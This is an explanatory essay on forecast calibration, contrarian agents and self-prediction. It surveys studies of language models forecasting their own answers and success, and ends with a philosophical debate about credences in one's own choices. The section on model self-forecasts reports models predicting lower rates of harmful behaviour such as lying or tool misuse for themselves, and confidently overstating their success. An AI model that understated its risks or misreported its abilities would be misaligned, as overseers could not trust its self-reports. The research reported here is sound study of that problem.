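But the forecaster's certainty of being calibrated comes from the same credences that produced the forecasts. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent will always forecast a 50% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads every time, the forecasts will always be 50 percentage points below the observed frequency. Dawid's theorem still holds, because this forecaster gave an endless run of heads a probability of zero. The theorem shows that coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated, but an outsider needs some other reason to trust them.

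### A rule that defeats any fixed method

A more open-minded forecaster would learn from the run of heads. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after heads on h of n days. If every day comes up heads, that probability approaches 1 as n grows.

In 1985 David Oakes proved that no method of this kind is calibrated for every sequence, and Dawid, in a comment on Oakes's paper, gave a simple rule that shows why. The event happens exactly when its forecast is below ½. Here is what the rule does to Laplace's forecasts:

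| Day | Forecast | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | No |
| 2 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/2 | No |
| 4 | 2/5 | Yes |
| 5 | 1/2 | No |
| 6 | 3/7 | Yes |

This continues forever. The event happens on half the days and the average forecast approaches ½, so the forecaster looks well calibrated overall. But the event never happens on days when the forecast is exactly ½ and always happens on the others.

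The argument works for any method that computes its forecast from past outcomes. The event happens on every day with a forecast below ½ and on no day with a forecast of ½ or more. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points in the long run.

The sequence is not random. If a program can compute the forecasts, a slightly longer program can compute the outcomes, so a second forecaster who knew the first one's method could predict every outcome with certainty. No single sequence defeats every method, although each method has one that defeats it.

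### Forecasts chosen by a random draw

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run by randomising, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to spoil its record. The forecaster calculates probabilities for several possible forecasts and draws one of them. The opponent may know the method and everything that has happened so far, but must fix each day's outcome before the draw.

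Foster published a simpler version in 1999. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands and always forecasts the middle of a band. It tracks how often the event has happened after each forecast. If a band is unused, or its frequency lies inside it, the forecaster picks that band. Otherwise, every band's frequency is too high or too low for the band. The frequency can't be too low for the bottom band or too high for the top one, so there must be two neighbouring bands where the event has happened too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one.

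Suppose these are the bands from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6. On days with a forecast of 0.45, the number of events so far exceeds half the number of days by 3. On days with a forecast of 0.55, it falls short of half by 1. The forecaster draws 0.45 with probability ¼ and 0.55 with probability ¾. If the event happens, the excess of 3 has a ¼ chance of growing and the shortfall of 1 has a ¾ chance of shrinking. Weighted by the size of the errors, these effects cancel, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. If the event doesn't happen, both effects reverse and cancel again. The opponent therefore can't choose an outcome that makes the record systematically worse.

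To measure calibration, take each forecast value p, square the difference between p and the frequency of the event after that forecast, and weight the result by the share of days with that forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that randomised forecasts can bring the total as close to zero as we like, whatever the sequence of outcomes. (A forecaster who uses a pseudo-random generator needs to keep the seed secret, because an opponent who can compute the draw can apply Dawid's rule to it.)

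A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events, so calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. A badly calibrated forecaster can still know a lot. ICLR Blogposts describes a model that gives 90% confidence to half of an image classifier's answers and 70% to the other half. The classifier is right on 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. Both confidence levels are too high, but discarding the lower-confidence answers raises accuracy from 50% to 80%.

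### An agent that reads the forecast

An agent could follow Dawid's rule. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* imagines a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a contrarian called Bob. When Bob sees a forecast of how likely he is to do something, he does it if the probability is below 50% and doesn't otherwise. The machine predicts Bob as well as it predicts anyone else while he can't see its forecasts. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

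No answer is accurate. Askell sets out the conflict as three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Prediction: some process always accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: somebody can run the second process with the first one supplying its predictions.

The same structure appears in the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and there we give up Prediction. In the paradox of the time traveller who sets out to kill a grandparent, we usually give up Rebellion. We could instead suppose the machine happens to break down every time somebody tries the experiment with Bob, but Askell finds this unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain why the two processes could *never* run together.

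Bob can follow his rule without any randomness, so even complete information about him doesn't make an accurate forecast possible if he will read it. Askell thinks this may not matter much, because the forecast is one of the causes of what it is supposed to predict. That seems right. An observer who can see both Bob's rule and the number on his screen can predict him perfectly, and so could the machine if it hid its forecast from him.

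The philosopher James Joyce has argued that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". If so, an agent's forecast of its own act shouldn't affect what it does. Askell replies that if someone enjoys defying predictions, it isn't a fallacy for them to take those predictions into account. This is still true if they make the predictions themselves, but they will then either mispredict their own action or fail to act on their preferences.

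### When a consistent forecast exists

Let g(q) be the probability that an agent acts after seeing a forecast of q. The forecast is consistent if

g(q) = q,

so that showing it to the agent doesn't make it wrong. If g is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, a consistent forecast always exists. At q = 0, g(q) can't be less than q, and at q = 1 it can't be more. Somewhere in between, the two must be equal.

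For example, suppose g(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q. This agent is also contrary, since it acts 90% of the time when shown a forecast of 0 and 30% of the time when shown a forecast of 1. But if we show it a forecast of 0.5625, it acts 56.25% of the time.

For Bob, g(q) is 1 when q is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so it jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling q. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). The best forecast to show Bob is then ½, which still has a penalty of 0.25. Randomising between 0.49 and 0.51 doesn't help, because Bob chooses after the draw, whereas Foster and Vohra's opponent had to choose before it.

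A small random error in how Bob reads the screen is enough to restore consistency. Suppose he misreads the forecast by up to 0.01 in either direction. His probability of acting then falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and a forecast of ½ is exactly right. Reflective oracles, an idealised tool for agents that reason about each other, similarly avoid contradiction by randomising at the threshold.

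Logical induction faces the same problem, because it covers statements about its own prices. Consider the statement "this statement is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond continuously to prices, so they can't switch from buying to selling over an arbitrarily small difference in price. The price of this statement then approaches 50 cents. On any given day, the statement is still true if the price is slightly below 50 cents and false if it isn't, but traders can't respond sharply enough to exploit such a small difference.

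A jump doesn't always prevent consistency. A conformist who acts exactly when the forecast is ½ or more has two consistent forecasts, 0 and 1. Both are perfectly accurate if shown, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either, and whichever one the forecaster shows will determine what the agent does. (FixDT, a proposed theory of decision, has the agent itself choose among its consistent forecasts.)

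For a deterministic agent in a known complete state, g(q) can only be 0 or 1, so any consistent forecast must also be 0 or 1. A language model that reads a forecast of its own answer in the prompt and decodes greedily is such an agent if nothing else varies. For this model, a forecast of 0.56 can be consistent only if g averages over something the description leaves out, such as the seed or the exact wording of the prompt.

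### What a forecast for one case could mean

Most systems never see the forecasts people make about them, so a forecast of 0.7 for one ticket doesn't affect that ticket, which has only one outcome. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) allow that each individual case may have a true probability of exactly 0 or 1, and point out that an observer can't tell from the outcomes alone whether it does.

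Their starting point is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A forecaster is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if within every group the event happens in about a share v of the cases with forecast v. The forecaster who gave every support ticket 70% isn't multicalibrated once billing tickets count as a group, because the system passed on 90% of them. The forecaster who said 90% for billing tickets and 50% for technical tickets is multicalibrated for those two groups, but may not be if we add tickets that arrived at night as a third.

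Outcome indistinguishability turns this into a contest. Take a real case i with its real outcome o, and compare it with a case whose outcome somebody has drawn at random using the forecaster's probability for that case. Various tests try to tell the real pairs from the simulated ones. Each test A looks at a pair and answers 1 or 0. The forecaster is outcome indistinguishable, up to an error ε, if every test in the chosen collection satisfies

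|P(A = 1 on a real pair) − P(A = 1 on a simulated pair)| ≤ ε.

One test outputs 1 if the ticket is about billing and the system passed it on. Half the tickets are about billing, and the system passes on 90% of those, so on real pairs the test outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the outcomes come from the 70% forecaster instead, the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The gap is 0.10, so that forecaster fails the test if ε is less than 0.10. The 90/50 forecaster passes because its gap is zero.

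Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the forecaster. At the first level, the tests receive only cases and outcomes. At the second, they also receive the forecast for each case, and the requirement becomes equivalent to multicalibration for closely related groups. At the third, they can also query forecasts for any other cases, and at the fourth they have access to the forecaster's code. At the first two levels, a forecaster of moderate size always exists, however complicated Nature is. If the tests are circuits of size s, the forecaster needs a size of about s/ε², so cutting the error to a tenth requires a forecaster about a hundred times as large. The third and fourth levels require much more computation. Under plausible assumptions about what is hard to compute, no fixed power of s and 1/ε bounds the computation needed at those levels.

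A probability of ½ can make sense even in a deterministic world. Suppose the outcome is already fixed as 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, but no efficient test can distinguish the two. A forecaster who says ½ every time then passes all the efficient tests, and Dwork and colleagues regard that as the best feasible understanding of such a world. The far digits of π seem to be like this, except that each of the ten possible digits gets a probability of 10%.

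If the tests have enough compute to run a greedy network, one test could use the ticket's text to compute what the network will do and check whether the outcome matches. Real outcomes always match. Outcomes simulated from the forecasts match just as reliably only if the forecaster gives nearly every ticket a probability close to 0 or 1. If the network instead samples with a good pseudo-random generator and a hidden seed, forecasts equal to the sampling probabilities pass even when the tests can run the network.

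Passing the tests doesn't identify one true probability for each case, however. A forecaster who somehow knew every outcome, and so always forecast 0 or 1 correctly, would pass every test that the constant ½ passes. The two sets of forecasts would differ by 0.5 in every case, and no efficient test could show which was better.

Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, accepts that a single forecast has little meaning apart from the method that produced it. Even the choice of reference class doesn't fix the number, since two insurers can put a customer in the same class and use different mortality tables. The event doesn't have to be in the future, as long as the method doesn't have access to the outcome. On this view, a 10% forecast for a digit of π makes sense, and it was reasonable for Angelina Jolie to treat 87% as her own risk of breast cancer, provided she didn't take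 it for a fact about her body that any correct method would find.

If the event happens, a forecast of 0.6 will look better in hindsight than one of 0.4. But Höltgen argues that this comparison is little help in choosing a method for next time, and that we should judge methods and policies by their results over many cases. He supports this with a result that relies only on counting samples. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 20 percentage points on average over a large set of cases. Fewer than 0.4% of all possible 500-case samples from that set would show an average error below 5 points. A good record on a large sample is therefore good evidence about the whole set, provided the sample isn't biased.

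That gives someone with the support system's log a reason to trust a method on tomorrow's tickets, if they are the same sort of tickets and the system handles them the same way. The reasoning wouldn't apply to Bob, because the machine's 99% record came from people who hadn't seen its forecasts, and showing him the number changes the process that the record describes.

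## A language model forecasting its own answers

Askell's machine and Bob are separate systems, but a language model can forecast its own answers. In the basic self-prediction experiment, researchers show a model a prompt and ask what it would answer. In a separate conversation, they give the same model the prompt itself and record the answer. The model doesn't see the forecast when it answers, so it can't copy the forecast or defy it as Bob did.

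Much of this research builds on *Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues (2024). In one of their prompts, the model chooses between a reply in favour of a company charging customers for software updates (A) and a reply against it (B). To get a forecast, they ask the model about some feature of the answer it would give, such as whether it would pick the option that brings in more money.

Binder and colleagues trained two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted that behaviour on new datasets. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. The models' predictions about themselves were also better calibrated than other models' predictions about them. But the method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of long answers,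 and the skill didn't carry over to tasks very different from the training tasks.

It is odd that a model is wrong about its own output half the time, and it is unclear where its advantage over the other model comes from. Both puzzles are easier to discuss with a way of scoring forecasts.

### One hundred forecasts

Suppose a model that decodes greedily gets 100 prompts, each of which offers a choice between A and B, and does A on 70 of them. The Brier score averages the squared penalty that we applied to Bob's forecasts:

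Brier score = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is again the forecast and yᵢ the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B). Lower is better. Here are three ways in which the model might forecast its own choices:

| Forecasts of A | What the model does | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all 100 prompts | A on 70 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on 60 prompts, 0.4 on the other 40 | A on 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 | 0.15 |
| 1 on 70 prompts, 0 on the other 30 | A on all 70 and none of the 30 | 0 |

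With the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4, the squared errors sum to 54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² = 5.4 on the 60 prompts and 16 × 0.6² + 24 × 0.4² = 9.6 on the other 40. The total over 100 prompts is 15, an average of 0.15 per prompt.

All three sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't measure how much information the model has about its own answers. Forecasting 0.7 every time requires only the overall frequency of the outcome. The Brier score also penalises miscalibration. If the model forecasts 0.95 every time, its score rises from 0.21 to 0.2725, because being 25 percentage points too high adds 0.25².

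Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses this score to train a model because it rewards honesty. If A has probability p given everything the forecaster can observe, a forecast of c has an expected penalty of

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²,

which is lowest at c = p. For a greedy model that can't work out its own answer, p is the frequency of A among the prompts that it can't tell apart.

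Researchers often report discrimination separately, using a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt where the model did A had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen prompt where it did B, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the constant forecasts, about 0.79 for the 0.9/0.4 forecasts and 1 for the perfect ones.

### Getting single answers wrong

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour. A model got credit only for beating a dummy predictor which, like the constant forecast of 0.7, uses how often the model behaves in each way and ignores the particular prompt. Otherwise, a model whose answer changes on only 5% of edited prompts could get credit for being right 95% of the time by always forecasting "no change".

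Models generally beat the dummy predictor, but even strong ones mispredicted some simple cases. In one example, Zeng and his co-authors added a short misleading statement to a school-level maths problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had forecast that the edit wouldn't change their answer.

In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its solution to a programming problem would call one of several listed built-in functions. Only one of its five solutions did. Five is a small sample, but if 0.92 were right, only about one in 5,000 such samples would have a result that low. Opus had reasoned that one of those functions was the usual choice for this kind of problem, which may well be true of programmers but predicted its own solutions poorly.

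Models can do better than this when they predict only the start of a reply. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in the reply they would give to a prompt. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and were right between 38% and 60% of the time.

A second task in the same benchmark used ethical dilemmas. The researchers let a model reason about each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. Then, with reasoning switched off, they either asked it to decide or asked it to predict what it would decide after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its snap decisions to the choices it made after reasoning. This suggests some knowledge of where the reasoning will lead, although being asked for a prediction may simply make the snap decision more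 careful. (Naphade and colleagues found that in another model the request spread attention more widely over the text, and they offer a similar explanation.)

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests self-prediction without asking for a forecast. In its "Second Chance Game", a model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than in a control condition, and newer ones generally did better, but success was limited. Some may just have chosen more randomly.

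### Why a model can't just look up its answer

Under greedy decoding, a model's answer is fixed, like a digit of π. But the model must forecast the answer before doing the computation that produces it, so its uncertainty is the logical uncertainty that Garrabrant and colleagues describe.

One obstacle to such forecasts is limited computation. If a model normally writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the answer depends on more than 500 runs of the network, while a forecast given in the first token depends on only one. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a bomb can forecast its refusal from the topic alone. A long calculation may have no shortcut, in which case the model can only guess.

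One-word answers can also be difficult to forecast. The network processes its input through a series of layers. If it computes the answer only in the last few, little computation is left for working out a property of that answer, such as whether its second letter is a vowel.

Rates over many prompts are even harder to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, suggest that a single answer is represented in the run that produces it, but that a model's rate of giving in to pushback across a subject isn't represented in any single run. It depends on what the weights would do with many different prompts. A model could estimate the rate by running itself on a sample, but if the rate were 70%, it would need about 84 prompts to reduce the standard error to five percentage points.

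Rewording a question can also change a deterministic network's answer. Adding "What would you answer to the following question?" gives the network a different input from the question alone, so it may process the question differently. In the control condition of the Second Chance Game, the model was told that its answer had been "lost in transmission" and that it should choose again. This control was needed because the new wording was expected to change some answers by itself, even at temperature 0.

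In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including those details changed the model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 3.85 on average, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 47. The researchers then left the details in and asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without them. Its answers were 9.24 away in log-odds from the decisions it actually made without the details, farther than the 3.85 it was off without this instruction.

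### Forecasting and running

Christian and Mazor then gave the model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. If the prompt omits someone's race, the copy doesn't have to imagine not knowing it. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of the cases where it had to estimate what it would decide without such details. It always removed explicit mentions of race and gender from the prompt, but sometimes left "he" or "she" unchanged.

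Running a fresh copy of a model on a question gives exactly the answer that the model would have given, apart from differences due to sampling and rounding. But the model is then reporting an answer it has already produced, rather than forecasting one. The two are easy to confuse in a model that reasons before it replies, because it can write out a full answer in its reasoning and then describe it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether they would solve short programming tasks, and switched reasoning off so that the models couldn't solve the tasks before forecasting.

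When a run takes little time and compute, running the model is a better way to learn its answer than asking it for a forecast. But a single attempt at the coding tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) could take about 15 minutes, and a forecast may be needed to decide whether the attempt is worth making. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be tried first, because the trial would send the email.

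### Self-knowledge or knowledge of models in general

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helps cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then uses it to judge whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Temperature affects how erratic the sentence is, so a correct judgment can meet the definition.

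Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can say whether you have a fever, but not by introspection, since anyone could read the same thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

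They also tested the elephant example on four models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the setting was. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. This second result isn't very informative, because an advantage could hardly show up when none of the judgments were more accurate than guessing.

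Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models with different training may differ in ways that have nothing to do with introspection. Binder's experiment comes closer to addressing this concern, because the outside model had the same training data and still did worse.

A model may also predict its answer just by starting to answer. If it treats every question of the form "what would X say?" as "what is the natural thing to say here?", it will be right about itself more often than about anyone else, even if it has no idea who X is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this kind of simulation gives a model privileged access, meaning information that an outsider can't get from the input alone. But they deny that it is enough for introspection in a strong sense, which would also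 require the model to represent its own internal states as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a model predicts itself better than other models can because it predicts with the same learned concepts it uses to answer, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of how it processes anything.

More recent experiments have had mixed results on whether models predict themselves better than other models can. Naphade and colleagues found that models without any special training predicted themselves better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder's comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, asking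 whether changes to a prompt would change the answer. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three model families, but they don't think the gains consistently came from privileged access.

Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest test, measuring 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each academic subject when a user pushed back. They compared several ways of predicting which situations would produce the highest rates, using a correlation where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

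| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

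A model's forecasts about itself were no better than its forecasts about AI agents in general, and its self-forecasts fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because on some evaluations nearly all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones, though the data can't rule out a small advantage.

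Asking models about themselves instead of AI agents in general did make one difference. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that people should not be reassured when a model predicts that it would not act harmfully.

These results are compatible with Binder's. A model may have an advantage in predicting a short answer, because it can carry out part of the same computation, but none in predicting a rate over hundreds of prompts. Qwen and Llama showed no advantage, which suggests that even the advantage in predicting short answers depends on the models and the task.

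Calibration does not depend on the source of the information behind a forecast. If assistants similar to a model refuse a certain kind of request 70% of the time, and the model is typical of them, then its forecast of 0.7 based on that rate will be calibrated. The forecast will be wrong if the model is unusual, which is when people would most want a forecast from it.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour brings back the problem of consistent forecasts, because the forecasts must match the behaviour of the weights that the training produces. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, the models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved. Their forecasts therefore partly described the models as they were before training. Zeng and colleagues usually measured behaviour only once, before training, reasoning that their training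 changes the model only slightly.

### Forecasting success

A model can forecast whether it will succeed at a task without predicting what it will write. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for such forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model made each forecast, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Average forecast after the work | Actual success | AUROC before | AUROC after |
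|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident. They also distinguished successes from failures slightly better before doing the work than after, perhaps because finished code looks plausible even when it is wrong. But with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance.

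The researchers fitted a formula to the results that cut the average gap between GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts and the observed frequencies from 42 points to 1, without giving the model any new information. But a formula of this kind keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The adjusted forecasts are calibrated much as a forecast of 0.7 on every prompt would be.

Other work from the second half of 2026 also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and forecast their chance of completing it. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By contrast, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that coding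 agents underestimate their own speed. Anthropic's Fable overestimated how long it would take by a factor of three, and OpenAI's Sol by a factor of seven.

A model's actions may reveal more about its likely errors than the percentages it gives. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or search for help first. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong, so they evidently had some information about where they would fail.

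Hathidara trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to play a text game about household chores and to give, at every step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. Training rewarded the model for a good Brier score as well as for succeeding. This reduced the average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequency of success from 42 percentage points to less than 12, without making it worse at the game.

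Some of this apparent foresight may come from simple cues. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara compared the trained model with a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. The formula predicted success better than the model did in two of three environments, presumably because failing attempts tend to run longer. But the model's forecasts still helped predict success after he corrected for both cues.

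From the first step, the trained model could recognise which *tasks* it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling which *attempts* at the same task would fail. This is expected, because all attempts at a task start from the same situation and diverge through later draws that the model can't predict without the seed.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to do each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the results of its earlier attempts as it went along.

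GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and earned more, although it barely improved at predicting which tasks it could do. It already had some ability to rank tasks by its chance of success, but this didn't raise its profit until it started declining contracts. All the models continued to forecast success rates above 50%, even after failing half the time. Their decisions were still roughly rational given those forecasts, and they accepted bad contracts because the forecasts were too high.

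## A person offered a bet on her own choice

The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment paid for success, which a model can't bring about just by choosing it. But someone who bets on her own choice can make sure she wins. Suppose Nora is choosing between a concert (A), which is worth $10 to her, and a film (B), which is worth $9. A friend who knows her habits thinks she is 70% likely to choose the concert. Can Nora have the same credence while she is still deciding?

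The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that she shouldn't. Levi's slogan for the view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that an agent who is making a choice doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she doesn't give them any probability at all. Both concern only the choice she is making now. Levi allows Nora to have credences about what she will choose next week, just as she might about anyone else's choices.

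The weak thesis has some appeal, since someone who is certain she won't see the film seems to have nothing left to decide. But Nora might be certain of this only because she is certain she won't consider the film, and still believe that she might go if she did consider it.

Rabinowicz took Spohn and Levi to mean that an agent with act credences is incoherent. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) rejects that reading. Nora can coherently be 70% confident that she will choose the concert, but this credence is a "useless epiphenomenon" that plays no part in her decision. Levi objects to using one number both as her credence in A and as the rate at which she will bet on A.

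Levi also adjusts the weak thesis so that it depends on whether Nora has ruled an option out. An option can have a probability of 0 without being ruled out. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, for example, the share of heads could fail to approach one half, even though the probability of that is 0.

### Two tickets

A standard way to measure someone's credence is to find a bet they consider fair. If you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $5 if it rains for the same price, $3.50, your betting rate for rain is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

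Now suppose that someone offers Nora a ticket that pays $5 if she goes to the concert, or one that pays $5 if she goes to the film. If the price is c dollars, she ends up with the following:

| | Concert (A) | Film (B) |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 10 | 9 |
| Concert ticket | 15 − c | 9 − c |
| Film ticket | 10 − c | 14 − c |

Without a ticket, the best she can do is $10. With the concert ticket, she can get 15 − c, which is at least 10 if c is no more than 5, so she would pay up to $5 for it. With the film ticket, she can get 14 − c, so she would pay up to $4. Her betting rates are therefore 5/5 = 1 for the concert and 4/5 = 0.8 for the film. These add up to 1.8, but her credences should add up to 1 because she will do exactly one of the two.

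The rate for the film also changes with the size of the prize. If the ticket pays S dollars, where S is at least 1, Nora will pay up to S − 1, so her rate is 0.5 for a $2 ticket and 0.99 for a $100 ticket. She cares only about her net gain, which has to be at least $1 to make the film as good as the concert. Spohn's version of the argument relies on this changing rate, because a credence ought to give the same ratio of price to prize whatever the prize is.

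Her buying and selling prices aren't even the same. She would sell the film ticket for one cent, because she could then go to the concert and avoid paying out. Yet she would buy the same ticket for $4.

Levi's version starts from the rate of 1 for the concert. If that rate is Nora's credence, she is certain that she will go. By the weak thesis, the film is then not an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options anyone has are the ones it would be rational to choose. Rules of rational choice would then never exclude any option. Levi finds this unacceptable and concludes that an agent shouldn't have credences about her current options.

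### What the rates fail to measure

Levi points out that this argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and the example gives a good reason not to. Someone with rates like these would normally accept a Dutch book, buying both tickets at a certain loss, but Nora won't. After she buys the film ticket for $4, the film is worth $14 to her and the concert still $10, so she will pay at most $1 for the concert ticket. If she buys the concert ticket first, for $5, she won't pay anything for the film ticket. Either way she spends at most $5 on the two tickets, and one of them pays her $5. The total of 1.8 is the sum of her rates in two different situations, and in each the offer changes what she has reason to do.

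Rabinowicz accepts that Nora has no betting rates for her options of the kind needed to measure credence. But he thinks we should conclude that someone can have a credence without a matching betting rate. An offer can change a credence even when the bettor has no control over the outcome. If a stranger offers you a bet on a horse, for instance, you may suspect they know something and become less confident in the horse, but that doesn't mean you had no opinion about it before.

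The betting argument may also prove too much. A ticket offered to Nora today that pays $5 if she chooses a film next Friday gives her a reason to choose one. By the same argument, she would have no credences about her future choices, but Levi says she can have them. A defender could reply that we should imagine that Nora forgets the bet as soon as she accepts it, so that it can't influence her on Friday. She can't forget a bet on the choice she is making now, because she decides about the ticket and the evening together. Rabinowicz finds this reply convincing as a defence of the argument about betting rates, but the reply leaves open whether Nora has credences that the bets don't measure.

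Rabinowicz and Levi also disagree about what the $5 price means. Rabinowicz objects that Nora is willing to buy the concert ticket *and go to the concert*, which doesn't imply that she would buy the ticket on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate unless he is sure he will change lanes. Levi replies that Nora controls whether she does both, so she has no such doubt, and that she wouldn't be deliberating if she didn't control it. This seems right, but it means she would pay $5 because she can make the ticket win, so the price is a poor guide to what she believed before the offer.

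If the concert and the film were each worth $10, Nora would pay up to $5 for either ticket alone, which gives two rates of 1. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay $5 each for both, and that her preferences don't settle the price of either one. The first point is correct, but the second is hard to reconcile with Levi's own calculation, which gives a price of $5 for each ticket offered alone.

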